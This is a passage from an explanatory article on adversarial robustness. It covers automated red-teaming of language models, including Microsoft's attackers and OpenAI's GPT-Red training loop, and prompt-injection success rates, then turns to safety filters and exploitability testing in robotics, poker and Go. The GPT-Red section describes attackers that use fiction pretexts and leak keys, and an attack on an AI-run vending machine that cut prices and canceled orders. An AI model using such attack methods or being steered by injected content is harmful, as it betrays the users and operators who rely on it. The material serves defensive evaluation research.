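| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| Microsoft, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
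| Microsoft, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender on every test, though each Microsoft row comes from a single training run. But that defender answered 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from the original 99.2%.

The Microsoft defenders improved least on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attackers were too repetitive to prepare the defenders for unfamiliar jailbreaks. A typical attacker ended up presenting almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel and varied only the wording.

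Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to make the attacks less repetitive with two methods that keep a model's word choices more random. One left the attacks about as repetitive as before. The other made them somewhat more varied but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attacker still relied on a narrow set of pretexts. They think the attacker needs a reward for finding new strategies, because it currently has no incentive to abandon one that works.

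They stopped training when the attacker's success leveled off and kept that version of the defender, partly because further training might overfit it to the attacker's few tricks. They then tested it on fixed sets of prompts. The attacker's success could have leveled off because the defender was robust or because the attacker was stuck, and they would have had to train a new attacker against the defender to find out which.

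### GPT-Red

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is a much larger attempt to train against an opponent that learns. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. *GPT-Red* describes a loop with these steps:

1. The system picks a defender, a task for it, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a key.
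2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker may usually change only one item that the defender reads, such as a single search result.
4. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task.
5. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task. Both models then learn from the result.

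In early versions with a single defender, attackers kept using a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, which reverses the population methods used in games, where one agent faces many opponents. In one run with nine defenders, they tested attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender instead of using one attack that worked on all of them.

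A smaller experiment compared three attackers as training partners for a defender. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks without trying them out. The second was also frozen, but it could query the defender and revise each attack. The third could do the same and also learned alongside the defender, so it could get better at attacking over time. The defender that trained with the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against direct injections kept out of training.

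Later attackers in that experiment were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attackers were improving rather than cycling. The team also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. It became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

OpenAI tested the finished GPT-Red by rerunning scenarios from a public competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human competitors. It also attacked a working, AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI's researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

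### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Several tests of the result, all from *GPT-Red* or OpenAI's announcement of it, give very different impressions:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the public competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition's scenarios, with queries | Under 4% |
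| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

The replayed human attacks are a fixed test, and the 0% excludes one success that was a grading error. The last row is deliberately hard because OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how well they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the failures in this row may also be grading errors, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the model was trained on similar attacks.

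The figure under 4% comes from the most realistic of these tests, because GPT-Red could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. The rate had fallen with every model since GPT-5.3. This rate is an average over attempts, whereas the 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show how much the success rate fell. OpenAI tested the model without the extra safeguards in its products, which probably made attacks easier.

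During this test, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks but was no longer learning, like the second attacker in the smaller experiment. *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker finished training before it supplied attacks for GPT-5.6. It had learned to attack models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then learned to resist it, so it was not a new adversary in the test.

OpenAI's researchers don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. That test matters because defenders in the Go experiments usually beat the attackers they had trained against but lost to the next one. GPT-Red's low success rate doesn't show how well a new attacker would do, because GPT-5.6 was trained on data from GPT-Red. A new attacker might still find few weaknesses, especially since GPT-Red had practiced on many defenders and could change tactics.

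GPT-Red also had less training with images, long conversations and jailbreaks than with text injections. The results for injections may not apply to requests for dangerous information.

OpenAI published GPT-5.6's prompt-injection test results in an update on August 3, 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct attacks, which succeeded 0.05% of the time. It also notes that the figures come from OpenAI's own tests and calls for independent ones.

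### Current models and repeated attempts

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) reports figures from outside OpenAI. It gives success rates on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections for a single attempt and for an attacker with up to 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
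| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Its 3.1% for one attempt is similar to OpenAI's figure of under 4%, but this test shows almost no improvement over GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the two models' training differs less than it might appear from their names. Even so, OpenAI's own exercise showed a clear gain between them. The extra training may have helped mainly against GPT-Red's style of attack, but a single comparison can't confirm this, because the two tests may also have used different scenarios and settings.

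Anthropic's models do much better here. Attackers succeeded less often against Opus 5 with 15 attempts than against Sol with one. But it is unclear where the bloggers got these figures, and a benchmark that ranks a company's new model first is most convincing when the company had no part in running it.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker with $k$ attempts would succeed with probability

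$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For Sol, with $p = 0.031$ and $k = 15$, this is about 38%, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. For Opus 5 it is about 3.0%, compared with a measured 2.0%. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at the hard ones add little. Extrapolating from a single attempt can therefore overstate the danger, though it can also understate it if the attacker learns from each failure or the test leaves out the easiest scenarios.

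The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older results from the security company Gray Swan, whose attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached up to 92%. Gray Swan considered these attacks very strong, and Opus 5's 0.2% comes from a different benchmark, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress. The older figures also don't describe Google's current models.

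OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. The company repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are more informative, particularly if the attackers trained against the finished model and had supplied none of its training data.

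## Safety guarantees against every permitted opponent

No matter how many opponents a developer samples, the next one may do something new. Control engineers instead specify what an opponent is physically able to do, then work out the situations from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent chooses. If the agent never leaves those situations, no opponent within those limits can cause a violation, even one that has trained against it for years.

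### A pursuit game worked by hand

A set of states is a robust controlled invariant set if none of its states is a violation and, in each of them, the agent has an action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the opponent does. The largest such set contains every state from which the agent can guarantee its safety forever.

In a small example game, a pursuer chases the agent around six cells. Cells 1 to 4 form a square, and cells 5 and 6 form a dead-end corridor.

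| 1 | 2 | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Each turn, the agent steps to a neighboring cell or stays put. The pursuer sees this move, then also steps or stays put. If they end up in the same cell, that is a violation. There are 36 combinations of positions, 6 of which are violations. The pair (6, 5) means the agent is in cell 6 and the pursuer is in cell 5 when the agent is about to move.

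To find the largest safe set, we start with a list of lost positions containing only the violations and work backwards. In each round, we add every position where, whatever the agent does, the pursuer can reply with a move that leads to a position already on the list.

| Round | New lost positions | Why the agent can't escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5) | The pursuer is next to it in the dead end |
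| 2 | (5, 4), (6, 4) | It can only retreat to cell 6 or stay there, and the pursuer steps to 5 |
| 3 | (5, 2), (5, 3), (6, 2), (6, 3) | The pursuer steps to 4 and closes off the corridor |
| 4 | (6, 1) | It gets no further than 5 before the pursuer reaches 2 or 3 |
| 5 | None | |

The list stops growing after eight positions, so 22 of the 30 positions without a violation are safe. On the square, the agent can always move to a cell at least two steps from the pursuer. In cell 5, the agent is safe only if the pursuer is in cell 1 or cell 6, because the agent can then get back to cell 4 in time. In cell 6, it cannot prevent its capture, wherever the pursuer is. This includes position (6, 1), where the pursuer is still four steps away and no violation has occurred.

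Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) use the same backward recursion in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, but for a single agent whose environment changes randomly. They call a state potentially unsafe if every action has some probability of leading towards a violation. In the pursuit game, an opponent's choice replaces chance.

Suppose cell 6 holds a reward, and the agent trains against a pursuer that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. The agent can learn to fetch the reward every time without a violation. A pursuer that adapts would wait for the agent to enter the corridor and then step to cell 4. The backward calculation reveals this trap without anyone training the adaptive pursuer.

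### The reachability equation

The list of lost positions shows only whether each state is lost. Engineers usually want to know how close the agent will come to a violation, so they define a safety margin $g(s)$ that is negative when state $s$ is a violation. In the pursuit game, $g$ could be one less than the number of steps between the players.

Let $V(s)$ be the smallest margin that will ever occur from state $s$ onwards if the agent plays as safely as possible and the opponent does its worst. It is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the margin that the agent can guarantee after its best action and the opponent's most damaging reply. In symbols,

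$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\,g(s),\; \max_{a}\min_{b} V\bigl(f(s,a,b)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ the opponent's, and $f$ gives the next state. The minimum over $b$ is inside the maximum over $a$, so the opponent may react to the agent's action. The largest safe set consists of the states where $V(s) \ge 0$. In the pursuit game, $V$ is 0 in the 22 safe positions, because the pursuer can always get next to the agent but never catch it, and −1 in the others.

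This is a discrete form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, and solving it is called reachability analysis. The equation has other solutions too. For example, a constant lower than every possible margin satisfies it, so a learning algorithm could settle on the wrong answer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, use a discounted version,

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\min\Bigl\{\,g(s),\; \max_{a}\min_{b} V\bigl(f(s,a,b)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

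They prove that this version has only one solution, which approaches the true $V$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between the agent's policy and its motors. The policy proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the next state would stay in the safe set for every reply the opponent could make. If so, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise the filter substitutes one that passes the check. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the many versions of this idea in robotics. Some fighter jets carry a similar system, which takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground.

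A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a single agent trained with such a filter eventually performs as well as the best policy that never violates the safety constraint.

That policy may still earn much less than one that takes risks. In the pursuit game, the filter never lets the agent step from the square into the corridor, because the pursuer could always respond with a move that traps or catches the agent. The agent therefore never collects the reward in cell 6, even if the pursuer never moves from cell 1.

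### Approximating the safe set with ISAACS and MAGICS

The pursuit game has 36 states, whereas a four-legged robot described by 36 numbers would have $10^{36}$ if each number took only ten values. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of exact numerical methods at five or six variables. For systems with more variables, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$ and the actions that achieve it.

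*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three networks together: a controller to keep the robot safe, a disturbance policy to make it fail, and a critic to estimate $V$ from their simulated games. To keep the controller from overfitting to the latest disturbance, the method also ranks saved controllers and disturbances by playing them against each other.

The finished controller has no guarantee, and ISAACS doesn't simply trust it. Hsu and colleagues describe a check that runs while the robot operates:

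1. The filter imagines taking the proposed action once and then following the trained controller.
2. It calculates a region around that path that contains every position the disturbance could push the robot into.
3. It looks for collisions anywhere in that region, allowing for the robot's size.

If the region is clear, the robot has a way to stay safe, even if the networks are badly wrong about other situations. A poor controller therefore makes the robot too cautious rather than unsafe, because few proposed actions pass the check. The check still relies on correct limits for the disturbance.

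MAGICS tries to make the training itself more reliable. When a controller and a disturbance learn against each other, they can keep cycling through strategies without settling, as in self-play. MAGICS lets the disturbance learn faster than the controller, so that the controller always faces something close to the current worst case. The critic's updates also account for how both will respond to changes in its estimates. Training provably converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, but because the equilibrium is only local, a completely different attack might still succeed.

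In one test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while a disturbance pushed back. With one learning method, the MAGICS controller succeeded in 67% to 79% of games, depending on the disturbance, compared with 53% to 60% for ordinary adversarial training. With a stronger learning method, the two were nearly equal, at 63% to 81% for MAGICS and 60% to 80% for ordinary training. Some failures came from not getting the pendulum up in time, but these success rates are far below what we would expect of a safety guarantee.

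Wang, Hu and colleagues also had a person tug on a walking robot. Both policies they compared had trained in simulation with tugs of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS policy withstood tugs of varying strength from several directions, while the other policy failed under weaker tugs.

### Safety first, then competition

A robot in a competitive game has to win as well as avoid failure. In their September 2026 study, Wu and colleagues therefore split training into two stages, a method they call Safety to Competence (S2C). They first use MAGICS to train a safety filter against a worst-case opponent, ignoring the game. They then train the game-playing policy with the filter in place, and keep the same filter at deployment.

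Their main experiment is a touchdown game for two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 meters. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or is at fault in a collision. The robot that was moving faster towards the other is at fault. The game is zero-sum because this rule always blames exactly one robot. But a defender can exploit the rule by jumping into its opponent's path and stopping, since it can't be at fault while the other is still moving towards it.

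Wu and colleagues prove that if both robots have perfect filters and their policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter doesn't change safe actions, so a safe policy that did better in the real game would also do better in the filtered one, which contradicts the equilibrium.

A perfect filter keeps a robot safe against every action its opponent can take, as long as the robot starts inside the safe set. But the theorem about exploitability covers only opponents that also play safely. A reckless opponent might win more often than the theorem allows by reaching positions that a safe opponent would avoid and the agent never trained on.

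Wu and colleagues compared S2C with eight baselines. Four were standard methods: ending the episode at a violation, subtracting a penalty from the reward, CPO, and a Lagrangian method. The other four were the same policies with the S2C filter added only at deployment. Each method played 31,200 simulated games against the others. The safe rate is the share of games without a violation.

| Method | Win rate | Safe rate | Win rate, filter added | Safe rate, filter added |
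|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

The filter made all four baselines safer, but they still won far less often than S2C. Wu and colleagues explain that the baseline policies had never trained with the filter, so they kept proposing actions it had to block, while S2C's policy had learned to avoid such actions. S2C's policy also developed feints and sudden turns earlier in training, because the filter kept the robot steady while it explored.

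In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter after training sometimes made the agent worse. The early-termination policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and its safe rate hardly changed. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter to fix an agent that has already been trained.

CPO and the Lagrangian method enforce a violation budget in training, yet without the filter they had violations in about a third of the games in the table. This is some of the most direct evidence on how constrained agents behave against unfamiliar opponents. It would be stronger if we also knew how often they had violations against the opponents they trained with.

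S2C had violations in 10% of games too. Its opponents were simulated robots of the kind its filter had trained against, so unexpected abilities don't explain the violations. Either the filter was imperfect, or some positions made a violation unavoidable. The safe rate also seems to count collisions regardless of fault.

The strongest opponent in the evaluation beat S2C by a net 11 percentage points on average, equivalent to winning about 55% of games if there were no draws. Against the baselines, the margin was 54 to 75 points. Some of these opponents had no filter, so S2C coped fairly well with reckless opponents. But the opponents were the nine methods' own policies, and none of them had trained against the finished S2C agent, so it could be much more exploitable than these results suggest. KataGo would also have looked hard to exploit if researchers had tested it only against other Go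 programs.

In the hardware tests, S2C and the four standard methods, without the added filter, played the attack-and-defense game against a person. Each method played ten rounds in each role.

| Method | Touchdowns when attacking | Safe when attacking | Line held when defending | Safe when defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
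| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The person moved fastest against S2C, reaching 2.4 m/s on average when S2C defended, so S2C probably faced the hardest test. But with only two unsafe rounds in ten, the true rate of unsafe rounds could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Ten rounds also give a person little time to discover a weakness.

### Learning safety and performance together

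Li and colleagues train a safety policy and a task policy at the same time against two kinds of adversary, one that tries to cause violations and one that tries to lower the reward. Inside the current estimate of the safe set, the task policy is trained to maximize worst-case reward using only safe actions. Outside it, where an adversary can force a violation, the task policy ignores reward and copies the safety policy to limit the damage.

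They prove that this procedure finds the largest safe set and the best policy within it. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a world where the two players' actions fully determine the next state. Their practical version uses neural networks in continuous environments, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

In tests on a balancing cart, a racing car and a walking figure, a Lagrangian agent stayed safe without an adversary but violated the constraint under attack. Li and colleagues' agent stayed safe in both cases. A simpler version trained only against the adversary that attacks safety also stayed safe, even against the one that attacks reward. We would expect this from an agent in a robust invariant set, because its safety there doesn't depend on the opponent's objective.

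The comparison favors the new method, because its agent had practiced against the adversaries used in the tests and the Lagrangian agent had not. Those adversaries came from the new method's own training. They were also weaker than the agent. On the cart, for example, the adversary could push only half as hard.

The April 2026 algorithm by Ganguly and colleagues doesn't require the developer to know the dynamics in advance. It learns a model of how the world responds to both players, and keeps track of where the model is uncertain. In each episode, it picks an agent policy that does well in an optimistic version of the model, then an adversary that does as much harm as possible in a pessimistic one. In terms of cost, the agent's objective against a worst-case opponent is

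$$J_R(\pi,\mu) - \lambda\max\{J_C(\pi,\mu) - d,\; 0\},$$

with a large fixed $\lambda$. Unlike the Lagrangian price, this penalty doesn't sink to zero when the agent is under budget, and the agent gets no credit for being further under it.

They prove that over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total violation grows no faster than roughly

$$\beta_T^H\, C^H H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}.$$

Here $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the model's error bars, and $C$ depends on how sharply the dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty can change. If $\Gamma_T$ and $\beta_T$ grow slowly enough, the average violation per episode shrinks to zero. A similar bound holds for regret, the reward lost compared with the best safe policy when each policy faces its own worst opponent. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and policies, known reward and cost functions,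 and error bars that contain the true dynamics with high probability.

The factor $C^H$ makes the bound very loose. If all the smoothness constants are 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and for episodes of ten steps $C^H$ is about 255 million. If we ignore the other factors, the bound on the average violation falls to 1 only after about $6.5\times10^{16}$ episodes.

The bound also counts violations only against the adversary that the algorithm picks in each episode. That adversary should be strong, but it minimizes a mixture of reward and safety, so a different opponent could cause more violations. In experiments with a cart and a pendulum, the algorithm stayed within the safety limit while an unconstrained version didn't. This comparison is weak because the unconstrained version wasn't trained to stay within the limit.

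### When the assumptions are wrong

Each of these guarantees depends on the developer's assumptions about the opponent. Suppose the pursuer in the grid game can take two steps per turn instead of one. Cell 4 is within two steps of every other cell, so the pursuer can move there and catch the agent on the pursuer's next turn. The safe set shrinks from 22 positions to none. Real guarantees may be less fragile, but an opponent slightly faster than expected can still greatly reduce safety.

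The model of the agent's own body matters too. Suppose the agent's moves fail at random 1% of the time. The pursuer can stand next to the agent at the start of every turn, forcing it to move each time, so the chance of capture within 100 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The agent would rarely have to hurry against a pursuer that wanders at random, and the same flaw would seldom matter.

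Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, study safety filters for robots that learn their dynamics from camera images. They point out that a filter can overestimate safety if it relies on the model's most likely prediction. Their example is a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. Turning right to avoid an obstacle looks safe but can send the car into it, whereas driving straight past is safe whether or not the steering reverses.

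One solution is to plan for the worst outcome that is plausible given the training data. On a real robot arm, a filter that does this cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But the set of plausible outcomes can't be too broad. If it includes a car swerving while driving straight, no action looks safe, and the robot becomes needlessly cautious.

Unlike these unknowns, such as the oil on a spatula, an opponent might look for weaknesses in the filter. A learned filter might, for example, be wrong about one state in a thousand. The agent may almost never reach such a state in ordinary use, but an adversary can learn to steer it there, as with KataGo's circular groups. Wu and colleagues list a guarantee for imperfect filters as an open problem.

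### The price of caution

A guarantee against every opponent can make the agent very slow. Suppose the agent at the junction needs 3 seconds to cross and can't stop once it has started, and other cars can accelerate at 3 m/s². A car that has slowed to 5 m/s could cover

$$5\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3\times 3^2 = 28.5 \text{ meters}$$

in that time, so the agent can't go if that car is any closer. This defeats the feint, but the agent also has to wait for honest drivers who slow down to let it through. Even a car that has stopped 10 m away would hold it up, because from a standstill it could cover 13.5 m.

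Other people may learn to use this. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car saves some time $t$, but risks a loss $L$ if the car fails to stop, which happens with probability $p$. Stepping out pays if

$$t > pL.$$

With a human driver, $p$ is small but $L$ is enormous, so most people wait. If everyone knows that the car always stops, $p$ is zero and pedestrians gain by stepping out even if it saves them very little time. A stronger guarantee therefore gives people more reason to exploit it. The 2022 driving study mentioned earlier cites research suggesting that people may do this, though we can't infer from that how often they would. Manners, traffic law and doubts about the technology probably hold some people back.

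Usually the agent only loses time. But a car that keeps braking for pedestrians is more likely to be rear-ended, and the guarantee might not cover the car behind. A company whose cars get stuck will also be tempted to assume that other people will behave better, to get traffic moving, which weakens the guarantee against anyone who is actually hostile.

The developer can recover some speed without giving up safety. A perfect filter allows every action that is safe under its assumptions, so the agent can creep forward as long as it could still stop in time. This may persuade the other driver to wait. S2C's results suggest that an agent can learn to compete within such limits if it trains with the filter from the start.

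An agent can also be less cautious if it expects to know more soon. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's own learning in the safety calculation, so the robot can plan to react to what it learns about the other driver. Because the calculation includes how the other driver's actions affect the robot's beliefs as well as the cars' positions, it can account for a driver who slows down to look as if they are yielding.

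## Tests that would reveal exploitable safety

A guarantee covers only the opponents its designer allowed for, and most trained agents have none. Their developers have to rely on tests, which differ greatly in the weaknesses they can reveal.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fixed opponents | Failures with unfamiliar participants who aren't looking for a weakness | Failures that an opponent has to provoke |
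| Round-robin play | Weaknesses that another agent in the pool already exploits | Weaknesses that no agent in the pool exploits |
| Replayed attacks | Whether an old attack still works | Variants and new attacks |
| Fresh adversaries | Weaknesses of this particular agent | Weaknesses that the attack method can't find |
| Human attackers | Attacks that depend on an unusual idea | Attacks that need thousands of attempts or very precise timing |
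| Exact computation | The worst case over all permitted opponents | Anything missing from the model of the game |

The agent that enters the junction whenever another car slows would do well against recorded drivers, because few of them feint. It would also do well in a round-robin unless another agent had learned to feint. Replaying a known feint would expose this weakness, but only until the developer trained the agent on that feint.

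Computing exploitability exactly is the best test where it is possible. The software by Rudolph and colleagues computes exact exploitability for their five games in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Timbers and colleagues note that an exact calculation is also feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has about $10^{160}$, which is far too many. If violations replaced payoffs, the same kind of calculation would give the most violations an opponent could cause. But nobody has a complete list of the states and moves in real traffic, so for driving the result would be exact only for a simplified model of the road.

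### Agents that pass ordinary tests

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, compared ordinary tests with tests against fresh adversaries. They tried to improve their car-following imitation learner with data from about 11,000 earlier collisions. The new network learned one distribution of actions from safe driving and another from the last second before each crash. A penalty during training pushed the first distribution away from the second.

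Each follower drove 120 ordinary episodes, then faced five new adversaries, each trained against it for up to 2,500 episodes. Limits on the adversaries' speed and acceleration were meant to keep collisions preventable.

| Follower | Collisions in ordinary driving | Average collisions per new adversary | Episodes before first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0 | 800 | 245 |
| Learns a distribution of safe actions | 1 | 63 | 684 |
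| Also learns unsafe actions, no penalty | 2 | 51 | 1,998 |
| With penalty, picks actions at random from the safe distribution | 0 | 1 | 1,974 |
| With penalty, uses the average safe action | 0 | 0 | – |

The ordinary test barely distinguishes between these followers, since one or two collisions in 120 episodes could be chance. The first and last followers had no collisions in that test, but new adversaries caused 800 collisions with the first and none with the last. These adversaries had the same reward as those that supplied the collision data, so the last follower's result applies only to a familiar kind of attack.

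Tournament results can be just as misleading. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margin in every match among the top three programs was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, attacked two of those three and two older programs. They found with 97.5% confidence that each would lose over 3,180 thousandths per hand to the opponent that best exploits it. Each would lose less to that opponent by folding every hand, which loses 750 thousandths per hand.

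Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost to Slumbot in the competition. Timbers and colleagues saw a similar reversal in Go with two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns through self-play. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one. But an adversary trained against the weaker version won about 20% of games, compared with 40% for an adversary trained against the stronger version.

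Matches against people have similar limits. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the poker program DeepStack beat 10 of 11 professionals by a statistically significant margin. That is strong evidence of skill, but the professionals were trying to win a match rather than find the program's weaknesses. People make better testers if they can study the agent at length, like the Go expert who learned the circular attack from an adversary's games.

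### Why a failed attack proves little

Every search for an adversary gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost. Suppose the search finds a permitted adversary $\hat\mu$. Then

$$J_C(\pi,\hat\mu) \;\le\; \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} J_C(\pi,\mu) = C(\pi,\mathcal{M}),$$

because the maximum on the right already includes $\hat\mu$. A better adversary can raise the bound, but a worse one can't lower the true value. A successful attack therefore proves that the agent has a weakness. After a failed attack, the agent may be robust or the attacker may be bad at its job.

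Lisý and Bowling's method, called local best response, shows how much the attacker matters. On each turn, it does the following:

1. It queries the program's strategy to find how likely the program was to make its last move with each possible pair of private cards.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which cards the program probably holds.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, on the assumption that both players will only check or call from then on, unless the program folds immediately.

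This is a legal poker strategy, so on average it can't win more than the best possible opponent would. The table shows its winnings against Slumbot, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the right-hand column, it could only check or call during the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Actions available to the attacker | All rounds | Last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 496 |
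| Also bet the size of the pot or everything | – | 4,020 |
| Also bet everything or any of 55 other sizes | 763 | 3,763 |

Slumbot looks about eight times as exploitable in one of these tests as in another. With all 56 bets available, the attacker did much better when it had to wait before betting, because it is greedy and otherwise bets too much too early. An ideal attacker would do at least as well if it could bet earlier.

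Lisý and Bowling also describe a test in which local best response failed completely. They built a program that used exact information about the cards but planned for only four actions. Limited to those four actions, the best possible opponent would win 90 thousandths per hand, but local best response lost 536. A developer who saw only that loss might have thought the program was unexploitable. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403.

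Timbers and colleagues replaced the fixed assumption about later play with a neural network that learns how good each position is for the attacker. Their attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, without waiting for the later rounds. That is more than the 522 and 763 in the table but far less than the 4,020. A simple attack that uses expert knowledge can outperform a more general one, so a developer should try both.

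The Go results also changed with how the adversary was trained. The adversaries that won 20% and 40% of games had trained only against AlphaZero at full strength, with 800 steps of search per move. An adversary that started against AlphaZero with one step of search and worked up to 800 in stages won about 90%. The 20% and 40% figures are therefore only lower bounds on how often the worst opponent would win, and the version of AlphaZero that lost 20% of games could still be more exploitable than the one that lost 40%.

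### Searching for rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for failures that random testing would rarely find. They trained simulated humanoids to stay standing and simulated cars to avoid hitting walls. A typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes when it started from random poses. Even a test of 300,000 episodes, more than it was trained on, would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

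Their search learns from weaker versions of the agent:

1. Record which starting conditions led to failures earlier in training, when failures were common.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from any starting condition.
3. Draw 1,000 or more random starting conditions and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat until it fails.

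The search needed a median of 33 episodes to make a humanoid fall and 5 to make a car crash, while random testing needed 110,000 and 1,000. The search's figures correspond to failure rates of about 3% and 20%. An opponent who could choose the humanoid's starting pose or the shape of the car's track could cause failures at those rates, even though failures are rare in random tests.

Uesato and colleagues also tried starting test episodes from the poses that had caused falls during training. This usually found a fall faster than random testing, with a median of 10,000 episodes. For one of the five humanoids it found no falls, although that humanoid still fell from other poses. Replaying old attacks can miss remaining failures in the same way.

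The predictor can also help estimate the ordinary failure rate. If random testing draws starting condition $x$ with probability density $p(x)$ and the search draws it with density $q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction gives less weight to conditions that the search chose unusually often. For a humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. But this is the rate under $p$, and an adaptive opponent would bring about the dangerous conditions more often.

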